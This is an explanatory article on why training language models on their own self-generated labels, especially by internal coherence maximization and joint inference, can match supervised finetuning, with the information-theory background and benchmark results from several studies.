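# Why training a language model without labels can match supervised finetuning

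## Why matching labelled training without labels is surprising

Label-free elicitation means getting a language model to perform a task using only unlabelled inputs and the model's own outputs. Typically, the model guesses an answer to each question in a dataset, a search procedure revises some of the guesses, and researchers train the model on the resulting answers as if they were correct. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reported that on two benchmarks, one of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, models trained this way scored about as well as the same models trained on the correct answers.

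The result is surprising because nobody gave the models any information about the correct answers. The models' unaided guesses were also poor, at about 60% accuracy on the misconceptions and 48% on the mathematics. Wen and colleagues at first doubted the finding and suspected that the real labels had leaked into training. They repeated the experiment on several datasets, then copied the questions into a new file without the labels and reran the method. The result held, and one coauthor also reproduced it with separate code on a different model.

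### Basic terms

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Researchers can use it as a classifier by ending the passage where the answer belongs. For example, one question in TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions, is which cities get less rainfall than Boston. The passage includes the claim "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston" and ends with "I think this Claim is". If the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False", its answer counts as True, which is correct here.

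Prompting means steering a model through its input text alone. A zero-shot prompt contains the item and perhaps some general instructions. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples first, in this case other claims with their labels. In-context learning is the model's use of these examples without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In supervised finetuning, researchers adjust the weights until the model gives a high probability to the externally supplied label for each training input, then test it on items it has not seen.

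Golden labels are the benchmark's correct answers, as distinct from a single human annotator's labels, which may be wrong. For Alpaca, a dataset of paired assistant responses, Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four people as the golden label for each test item. The training set has only one person's judgement per pair.

Most of the theory uses log probabilities, which turn products into sums, so a researcher can score a whole set of labels by adding one number per label. For example, if a model gives one label a probability of 1/2 and, given that label, gives a second label a probability of 1/4, the pair has a probability of 1/8. In base-2 logarithms, this is −1 plus −2, or −3. A score closer to zero means the set is more likely.

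### Earlier methods

Training a model on labels it produces itself is older than today's language models. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained an image classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. At every update, Lee used the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as its label, called a pseudo-label. Lee gave these pseudo-labels no weight at first and then raised the weight slowly, so that the network learned from real labels before pseudo-labels. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, pseudo-labels reduced the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15%, and to 10.49% when Lee added a stage of unsupervised pre-training. The same network reached 3.72% with 3,000 true labels and no pseudo-labels.

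Pseudo-labelling therefore supplemented a small set of true labels rather than replacing them. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that the method can also produce incorrect results when the network's predictions are unhelpful targets. A network whose early predictions are wrong then trains on its own errors.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, removed the labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the model's internal activations for both versions. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so as to remove the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then fits a small linear classifier, known as a probe, that converts each activation into a probability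 of being true. The loss for each question is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. The first term pushes the two towards a sum of one. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, and the second term rules this out by rewarding confidence.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search reached 71.2% accuracy. The better of two zero-shot baselines reached 67.2%, and a probe fitted to the same activations with correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy reported for contrast-consistent search relies on a little outside information, because the loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true" and the better of the two readings is the one reported. Wen and colleagues later ran the method on TruthfulQA and got 63.0%, compared with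 92.0% for finetuning on golden labels. Until 2025, the best-known label-free method therefore improved on zero-shot prompting but fell well short of supervised training.

### What the data-processing inequality forbids

The theoretical reason for surprise is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. In words, no computation on a body of data can increase the information that the data carry about something else. Let Y be the correct answers, X everything the procedure starts from, and t(X) the output of any computation on X. Then

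I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about another. Adding random choices to the computation does not help.

In label-free training, the self-made labels and the finetuned model are both computed from the base model and the unlabelled questions, so neither can contain more information about the answers than the base model and the questions already contained together. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why anyone should expect self-training to help if it cannot create information.

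Part of the answer is that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With infinite computation anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but a real reader can use only the plain version. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as the amount by which seeing X reduces the lowest prediction error, measured in log probability, that a given family of predictors can achieve. If the family includes every possible function, this quantity equals mutual information and the inequality holds. If the family is limited, decryption can raise usable information from almost nothing to a great deal.

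Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording. Shannon's theorem still holds for the quantity he defined, but a different quantity matters for a model's test accuracy.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The program reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and a training algorithm, with no human data. The rules and algorithm are short to write down, so the classical measures imply that the trained network learned almost nothing. The example shows that computation can produce a great deal of usable structure. It is an imperfect parallel to a base model that labels its own questions, though, because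 the rules of a game determine who has won and the model has no comparable check on its labels.

A labelled probe by Burns and colleagues scored more than 16 points higher than zero-shot answers from the same models, which is direct evidence that models hold more knowledge than zero-shot prompting brings out. Huang and colleagues view self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge" of this kind, which makes it a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. The last stage uses no labels, but the model has already been trained on a large amount of human text, much of it correct.

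Golden labels add relatively little information. The TruthfulQA training set in the 2025 experiments had 2,560 true-or-false items, so its labels contain at most 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. Most of the knowledge needed to answer new questions must therefore already be in the model before finetuning.

These points show how the result is possible, but they don't explain why it happens. Some computations on a base model would make the correct answers easier to read off, while others would do the same for popular misconceptions or the tone of the text. An explanation has to show why training on labels the model generates itself tends to favour the correct answers.

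### What "matching" means

A label-free method matches supervised finetuning when the model it produces is as accurate on unseen test items, within measurement error, as the same base model trained in the same way on golden labels for the same inputs. Only their average accuracy has to match, so the two models may well fail on different items.

Where a method falls short, researchers often report the share of the gap that it closes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure of this kind for strong models finetuned on the labels of weaker ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the distance between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For label-free methods, zero-shot accuracy takes the place of the weak model's:

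share of the gap recovered = (label-free − zero-shot) / (golden − zero-shot)

The figures below are invented. The label-free method scores the same in each row.

| Case | Zero-shot | Label-free | Golden | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Better zero-shot prompt | 75% | 84% | 90% | 60% |
| Fewer golden labels | 60% | 84% | 85% | 96% |

The choice of baseline affects how much of the gap contrast-consistent search recovers. In their 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues report zero-shot accuracy of 62.8% for the models' raw predictions and 67.2% after shifting the decision threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. By the formula above, contrast-consistent search recovers 40% of the gap from the first baseline and 24% from the second. The adjusted baseline has an advantage of its own, because the researchers had balanced the datasets,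 which made an even split correct.

Zero-shot prompting may also be too weak a baseline. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds a baseline in which the prompt contains worked examples with random labels. These examples show the model the format and the kind of question, but not which answers are correct. A method that beats zero-shot prompting but not this baseline has gained nothing from the content of its labels.

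Whether label-free training matches labelled training can depend on how many labels the comparison uses. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which judge which of two responses is better, on top of Claude 4 Sonnet. The model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs outperformed one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

On TruthfulQA, training without labels scored 90.9 ± 0.6 and training on golden labels scored 92.0 ± 1.0. The ranges overlap, so it is fair to call this a match, although three training runs per method could easily miss a true difference of one point. A test of 1,000 items also has a sampling error of about 0.9 points at this level of accuracy, but part of that error cancels when the two models are compared because both answer the same items.

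### Why the result needs an explanation

Label-free training is of practical interest mainly for tasks where human labels are unreliable, since anyone can use the answer key when a benchmark has one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, whose safety no human reviewer could reliably judge. In a milder, existing case, Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on the true labels was right about 80% of the time.

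In that experiment the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers could check the result. For a task beyond human judgement there is no answer key, and nobody can calculate how much of the gap a method has closed. Confidence in the method then has to rest on an explanation of why and when it works. Success on current benchmarks is uncertain evidence that the method will work on such tasks because, as Burns and colleagues note, pretraining text already contains examples of people doing the benchmark tasks well, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues stress in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that the method still needs a task description or a set of principles written by humans.

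There are four main explanations, which overlap in places. In the compression view of Qiu and colleagues, label-free methods search for the set of answers that a pretrained model can encode in the fewest bits, and correct answers take few bits to encode because of pretraining. In the sharpening view of Huang and colleagues, models are often better at judging answers than producing them, so training can shift probability towards the responses a model itself scores highest. A third explanation is that the model can already do the task, and labels, whatever their source, mainly identify which task is meant. The fourth, error cancellation, is that the mistakes in a model's own labels are scattered enough for a model trained on those labels to learn the underlying pattern and correct many of the mistakes.

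## What the experiments found

Most of the measurements come from one algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025. Their January 2026 revision of the paper has a newer model and a more modest claim for the largest experiment. Other researchers have since tried ICM on moral judgments and survey answers. Two months before ICM appeared, a Swiss group published a related method, joint inference, and tested it on a wider range of tasks.

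### How ICM chooses labels

ICM takes a base model and a set of unlabelled items, and searches for a set of labels D with a high score on

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, the algorithm takes one item, puts all the other items and their current labels into the prompt as worked examples, and reads off the log probability that the model gives to the item's own label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the results:

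P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its label. A high total means that the model could guess each label from the rest, which usually requires the labels to follow some rule that the model can pick up from examples. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answers.

I(D) counts contradictions using a simple rule that the researchers write for each kind of task. For mathematics, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. ICM needs such a rule because a set in which every item has the same label is also highly predictable. After a long run of Trues, a language model assigns a high probability to another True.

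The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues always started α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They based this choice on the speed of the search on the training items, so the tuning used no correct answers.

With 2,560 true-or-false items there are 2^2560 possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM therefore builds up one set step by step:

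1. Pick about eight items, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another item. It can be new or already labelled, so the search can return to early mistakes. New items with a logical link to labelled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Prompt the model with the current labelled set and give the drawn item whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items. Adopt the best combination if it raises U.
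5. Compare U with its value before the draw. If U has risen, keep the changes. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T) and otherwise undo them.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a general search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it does not get stuck near its starting point. The "temperature" T is 10 at the first iteration and falls to 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) by iteration n. If the logarithm is natural, the search at the start has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5, and by iteration 2,560 the chance is about 1%.

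The algorithm has to repair contradictions between labels before it compares scores, because a correct new label may contradict an old wrong one. If the search scored the contradictory set as it stood, it would often reject the new label. Repairing first lets the algorithm change the old label instead.

The search deliberately starts with only a few random labels. In preliminary runs, labelling every item at the start, either at random or with the model's zero-shot guesses, often trapped the search in a poor set of labels. Starting with no labels left the model with too little context to recognise the task. In a test on 128 items per dataset, the search took two to four iterations per item on average.

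### A worked example

Suppose the task is to judge which of two replies is more harmless. Someone who cannot sleep gets one reply recommending a regular bedtime and another recommending a double dose of sleeping pills. Someone with a blocked drain gets one reply recommending a plunger and another recommending a mixture of cleaning chemicals. This gives four statements:

1. The bedtime reply is more harmless than the pill reply.
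2. The pill reply is more harmless than the bedtime reply.
3. The plunger reply is more harmless than the chemical reply.
4. The chemical reply is more harmless than the plunger reply.

Exactly one statement in each pair can be true. The probabilities below are invented, the logarithms are natural and α is 20.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P | I | U |
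|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −8.4 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −73.3 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −17.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.93 | −0.29 | 4 | −9.8 |

The correct labels, in the top row, score highest. In the next row, one pair of labels is correct and the other is wrong. The score drops sharply because no simple rule fits all four labels, which makes even the correct ones hard to predict.

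The third row reverses every label. The reversed labels also follow a clear rule that the model can infer from examples, so they remain fairly predictable. They score lower than the correct labels only because the statements contain the word "harmless", which biases the model towards the word's usual meaning. Mutual predictability is therefore much better at ruling out muddled labels than at ruling out a consistent mistake.

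Labeling all four examples True gives the highest mutual predictability in the table. This labeling still does not get the best overall score, because each pair contains a contradiction and the formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order.

The repair step can correct a label without drawing that statement again. Suppose the search has labelled statements 2 and 3 True and statement 4 False, and the label on statement 2 is a mistake left over from the random start. The search then draws statement 1, and the drain examples lead the model to label it True. Statements 1 and 2 now contradict each other, so ICM compares the two consistent options, the first two rows of the table, and chooses the first. This corrects the label on statement 2.

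### Results on four tasks

After the search, Wen and colleagues finetuned the base model on the labels and tested it on unseen items. They used two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and each of the three main benchmarks had between 2,048 and 2,560 training items.

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems. In the verification version, the model judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.1% after training on golden labels and 77.0% after training on ICM's labels. The golden labels depend partly on a model, because the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each intermediate step against the reference solution. The TruthfulQA result given earlier, which came from the 70B model, used golden labels that don't depend on a model in this way.

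ICM recovered about 96% of the gap on the mathematics task and 97% on TruthfulQA, by the formula in the previous section. It also improved greatly on contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that reached only 67.0% on the same mathematics task.

On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8B model and matched them only with the 70B model. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves as base models become more capable, which would make sense if it draws on knowledge already in the model. But two model sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

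Alpaca's training set has no golden labels, so the comparison is with single human judgments instead. A model trained on those judgments scored 65.5%, while one trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0%. The difference is modest, since the test has 933 items and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Still, the model's labels worked at least as well as people's for judging which response is more helpful and harmless, which is a loosely defined question.

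The author-gender task tests an ability that models have and most people lack. Training on the bloggers' self-reported gender gave 80.5% accuracy, and training on ICM's labels gave 79.7%. Human accuracy was 60%, measured on 100 test pairs, so it could be about five points off in either direction, which is too little to close the gap with the models. The same annotators were right on only 53.8% of 48 training pairs, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. A method that ignores human labels has an advantage when those labels are this poor.

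ICM also beat zero-shot prompting of Meta's chat models by a large margin. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the models had probably not been trained on these tasks, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their blog summary.

One objection is that the benchmark answers may have been in the pretraining text. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Meta's training data, but they point out that zero-shot scores were near chance and that they had rewritten the benchmarks as true-or-false questions. The low scores don't rule out the objection, because ICM is designed to bring out knowledge that zero-shot prompting misses, which could include partly memorized answers. This may be less of a problem for the author-gender task, since its correct answers are facts about bloggers rather than published solutions.

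The method fails on tasks where the correct labels depend on an arbitrary preference that the model has no way to guess. It did no better than chance when the researchers preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun.

### Training an assistant without human labels

The largest experiment replaced the human labels used to train a chat assistant. Developers usually train a reward model on human judgments of pairs of responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wen and colleagues kept this procedure but took the judgments from ICM.

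For the June 2025 version, the researchers drew nearly 400,000 response pairs from the data behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 of them using the older Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers trained a first reward model on those 6,000 pairs and used it to label the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the production human labels.

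The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model, for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the one trained on human labels. Both were much weaker than the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

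The production reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparison. The 60% therefore measures how often that reward model preferred one assistant's responses, and people might have judged differently. A reward model can also have blind spots, and an assistant trained with another reward model from the same company could benefit from them.

For the January 2026 version, the researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on 5,000 preference pairs and ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, again with a production reward model as the grader. In the summary of the first version, Wen and colleagues described the assistant trained without human labels as better than its human-supervised counterpart. In the revision, they claim only that the two are equal on average, and the one trained without human labels scores lower in mathematics and coding.

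One reason may be that Claude 4 Sonnet, the stronger model, could learn something from human labels that ICM did not bring out. In the revision, the advantage of 5,000 human labels over ICM's appeared only with Claude 4 Sonnet. For Claude 3.5 Haiku reward models, ICM's labels were slightly better. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, one for chat and one for mathematics, most of the reward models performed close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

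ICM's average on RewardBench improved with the stronger model, from 69% to 79% with 5,000 pairs, but human supervision improved by more, so ICM lost its lead. This complicates the idea that elicitation simply gets better with scale. Wen and colleagues think no label-free method can go beyond the model's existing abilities, but they still expect ICM to beat human supervision on tasks where future models far exceed human judgment. Experiments have so far covered only narrow cases of such tasks, like predicting an author's gender.

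The revision also adapts ICM to data of this kind. The original algorithm has to fit all the labelled items into one prompt, which is impossible when a single item can be thousands of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads). The scalable version starts with the model's own zero-shot labels and splits the items into several groups. For each group, it finetunes a model on the labels of all the other groups and uses that model to relabel the group. Where two labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is more confident about and changes the other. It then merges the groups, trains on the new labels and repeats the process. The scalable version therefore uses finetuning instead of worked examples to measure whether the labels predict one another.

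### ICM on moral judgments and group opinions

Researchers outside Anthropic have applied ICM in several later studies. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the original datasets to test whether simpler methods do as well as ICM's search. Others used the same algorithm on different tasks.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether base models can make moral judgments without human labels. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on samples from two collections of human moral judgments. One of them, Norm Bank, includes the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model has to label True or False.

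On 2,024 Norm Bank items, ICM's labels agreed with the human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from just above chance for Llama 3.1 8B to about 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. Finetuning on ICM's labels then raised accuracy a little further, and for three of the four models it worked slightly better than finetuning on human labels.

The comparison with human labels is less controlled than the one in the original ICM experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues describe finetuning chat models on human labels but base models on ICM's labels. Because the starting models differ as well as the labels, a tie does not meet the definition of matching given earlier. The 81% also measures the quality of the labels ICM assigned to the items it was searching over, not performance on new items.

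The second collection, ETHICS, divides moral questions by type, and the results varied between types. On everyday moral judgments, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% zero-shot to 86%, and the similarly sized Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, both models reached only 60%, up from 52% and 49%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 82% on these questions, but it had started at 76%. ICM's labels were less accurate than the predictions of models finetuned on human labels, although a further round of finetuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

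Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by checking whether each model affirmed 38 statements of human rights for each of 213 social groups. Base models failed in 11.97% of the 8,094 cases, chat models in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the desired answer is always to affirm the right, so an algorithm that drifts towards giving every item the same label would also do well. ICM is known to drift this way when nothing constrains it.

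Moral judgments of this kind have widely shared answers, but opinions differ from group to group. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict them. To predict opinions in one country, for example, the base model labeled a set of survey questions so that the answers were mutually predictable for someone from that country. The researchers then put these answers into a chat model's prompt as worked examples and asked it new questions about the same country. The golden label was the answer that most people in the group gave in the survey.

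With Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM worked about as well as golden ones. Accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's examples and 71.2% with golden ones on questions about national opinion, and 81.9% against 81.0% on questions about the views of American Democrats, Republicans and independents. In predicting which style of response a user prefers, the scores were 78.7% and 79.2%. A language model also graded free-form answers representing a political group, which averaged 4.29 out of 5 with ICM's examples and 4.44 with golden ones.

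Mahbub and colleagues repeated the tests on six models from three families. ICM beat golden labels in 8 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. For national opinion, however, only Llama 3.1 70B fully matched golden labels, and most of the other models recovered between half and two-thirds of the improvement. On three of the four datasets, the smallest OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's examples than with none. A model that knows too little about a group seems to produce useless or even harmful labels.

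Results also varied widely between countries. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method helps least where pretraining data on a population are thin or unrepresentative. In a follow-up on the three countries with the lowest scores, they gave the model the correct answers to four questions it was least certain about. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. It reached only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random, so most of the gain depended on which questions were chosen.

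Shi Feng co-wrote both this study and the original ICM paper, so the replication is not fully independent. Because the study tests only in-context learning, it also doesn't show how the chat models would have performed after finetuning on golden labels.

### Joint inference over many inputs

The closest independent result uses a different algorithm. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, start from the observation that zero-shot prompting treats every question separately. They look instead for the set of answers that the model finds most probable when it considers many questions together. For N questions, the score is

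(1/N) · Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, the questions and answers before n)

averaged over random selections and orderings of the questions. With N = 1, this is ordinary zero-shot prompting.

The score resembles ICM's mutual predictability, except that here the model predicts each answer only from the answers before it. The product of these probabilities is the model's probability for the whole sequence of answers. In ICM, the model predicts each label from all the others, so the total does not correspond to a single joint probability.

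Gadetsky and colleagues developed two ways of finding high-scoring answers. In one, unsupervised finetuning, a copy of the model with a small number of trainable weights answers each question separately. The original model then scores a batch of these answers together, and reinforcement learning adjusts the copy to produce higher-scoring answers. After training, the copy can answer a new question without examples in the prompt.

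On its own, this training tends to make the copy give the same answer to every question. To prevent this, the researchers add a term that rewards variety in the answers across the dataset, which plays a role similar to ICM's consistency rule. Because the term is largest when all possible answers are equally common, it suits datasets with a roughly even balance of answers and could hurt results on lopsided ones.

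The other method, unsupervised in-context learning, needs no training. The model first answers every question zero-shot. Then, over several rounds, it answers each question again with a random selection of the other questions and its own earlier answers to them in the prompt. Because the method needs only the model's outputs, it works with models whose weights are private. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy on a 100-class image task from 76.1% to 79.0%, compared with 79.5% for correctly labelled examples.

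Across 13 language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.1% accuracy zero-shot, 83.1% after unsupervised finetuning and 90.1% after supervised finetuning. Unsupervised finetuning therefore closed about 77% of the gap between zero-shot and supervised accuracy. This is a smaller share than in the headline ICM results, but it covers many more tasks.

The gap between unsupervised and supervised finetuning varied widely by task. On Amazon product reviews, unsupervised finetuning scored 96.1% and supervised finetuning 96.0%. The two were also within about a point of each other on film reviews, on sorting encyclopedia entries and news stories by topic, and on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Unsupervised finetuning did much worse on TREC, where the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for (61.9% against 93.7%), and on HellaSwag, where it chooses the most plausible continuation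 of a passage (65.5% against 87.1%). Vision tasks had similar gaps. A 4-billion-parameter model counted objects in photographs with 42.3% accuracy after training without labels and 85.4% after training with them.

Training without labels nearly matched supervised finetuning on the reviews and the news stories but fell well short on TREC, so an explanation has to account for both results.

In-context learning came closer to its supervised counterpart, averaging 79.3% without labels and 82.6% with them. This is partly because the supervised score was lower, as prompting with correct examples averaged 7.5 points less than finetuning on correct labels. That difference is also a reason not to treat the in-context results of Mahbub and colleagues as matching supervised finetuning.

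The most dramatic result is on GSM8K, this time with the model solving the problems itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 52.2% zero-shot to 91.4% with its own worked solutions in the prompt, and scored 89.9% with correct solutions instead. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 42.5% to 52.8% with its own solutions, and reached 55.7% with correct ones. Wen and colleagues warn that Qwen models have a serious problem with leaked benchmark data. The answer format may also have been the main thing holding Qwen back, since it gained almost 40 points from examples it wrote itself. The Llama figures are therefore a safer guide to what the method adds in mathematics.

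Gadetsky and colleagues say joint inference can help only if the model does better with correct examples than with none, because the method relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, correct examples raised the Qwen model's score only from 37.3% to 38.7%, and using its own answers as examples lowered the score to 36.4%.

### Scores side by side

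Scores are percentages of correct answers unless the task column gives another measure.

| Source and method | Task | Comparator | Label-free | Comparator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, ICM with finetuning | GSM8K verification | Golden labels | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| | TruthfulQA | Golden labels | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| | Author gender | Golden labels | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| | Alpaca | Single human labels | 68.0 | 65.5 |
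| Wen and colleagues, ICM reward model, June 2025 | RewardBench | Production human labels | 75.0 | 72.2 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, ICM labels | Failures to affirm rights (lower is better) | Chat models, zero-shot | 4.1 | 9.85 |
| Mahbub and colleagues, ICM in context | National opinion | Golden examples | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| | Political opinion | Golden examples | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| | Preferred response style | Golden examples | 78.7 | 79.2 |
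| | Free-form political answers (out of 5) | Golden examples | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised finetuning | Average of 13 language tasks | Golden labels | 83.1 | 90.1 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised in-context learning | Average of 13 language tasks | Golden examples | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | Golden examples | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Golden examples | 91.4 | 89.9 |

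## First view: the method finds the answers that pretraining makes most compressible

ICM and joint inference both look for answers that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues argue that such answers also take few bits to write down, and that this is why the methods tend to find correct ones. They posted the argument in January 2026 and later published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

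### Policies, priors and coherence

A deterministic policy gives exactly one answer to every question in the dataset. A prior assigns each possible policy a probability before anyone has seen labels for the task. Any language model can supply a prior, but label-free elicitation normally uses the pretrained model.

There are far too many policies for anyone to write out such a prior in full, but a language model can still give the probability of any single policy by working through the questions one at a time. Coherence is the logarithm of that probability:

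χ(π) = Σₙ log₂ p(aₙ | sₙ, the questions and answers before n)

where π is the policy, sₙ is the nth question and aₙ is the policy's answer to it. Coherence is essentially the joint inference score of Gadetsky and colleagues before any averaging.

The earlier answers can influence the model through in-context learning or finetuning. With in-context learning, they appear in the prompt as worked examples. With finetuning, the model predicts each answer and trains on it before moving on to the next question. Coherence is then the negative of the total loss on these predictions.

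This definition gives a single number only if the order of the questions makes no difference. For two questions, the condition is

p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) = p(a₂) · p(a₁ | a₂)

Qiu and colleagues call this the chain rule. Each side is a way to calculate the probability of the two answers together, so a reasoner who follows the laws of probability satisfies the rule. If the rule holds whatever answers came earlier, swapping two neighbouring questions in a long list leaves the total unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any order, so the total is the same for every order.

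Real language models satisfy the rule only approximately. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change the model's predictions. In finetuning, the order of the data affects the final model because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Suppose a model gives a pair of answers a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in one order and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in the other. The model then has no single joint probability for the pair, and the coherence is −1.74 or −1.47 depending on the order.

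Qiu and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that in-context learning and finetuning both resemble Bayesian inference, which obeys the rule exactly. They add that order should matter less when the questions are well shuffled, but concede that how closely the rule holds in practice is unclear. Averaging over many orderings, as in joint inference, makes the score depend less on any one of them, though the average may still not be a true log probability.

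### The sauces example

Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with two questions, one about which sauce a person uses on burgers and one about which sauce they use for dipping fries. In simplified form, the prior is:

| | Burgers: mayonnaise | Burgers: mustard | Burgers: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

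For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.30. For fries alone, ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise by the same margin. But mayonnaise on burgers guarantees mayonnaise on fries, so the pair has a probability of 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and a coherence of −1.74. If burgers get mustard, fries get ketchup only half the time, so that pair has a probability of 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent policy, although it is not the most likely choice for either food.

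However, the most coherent policy can be less accurate than others. If the table describes real people and the aim is to guess a random person's habits, mustard with ketchup gets 0.70 answers right on average, while mayonnaise for both gets 0.60. When the correct answers are a random draw from the prior, choosing the most likely answer to each question separately gives the highest expected accuracy. Coherence can improve accuracy only if the correct answers are easier to identify as a set than individually.

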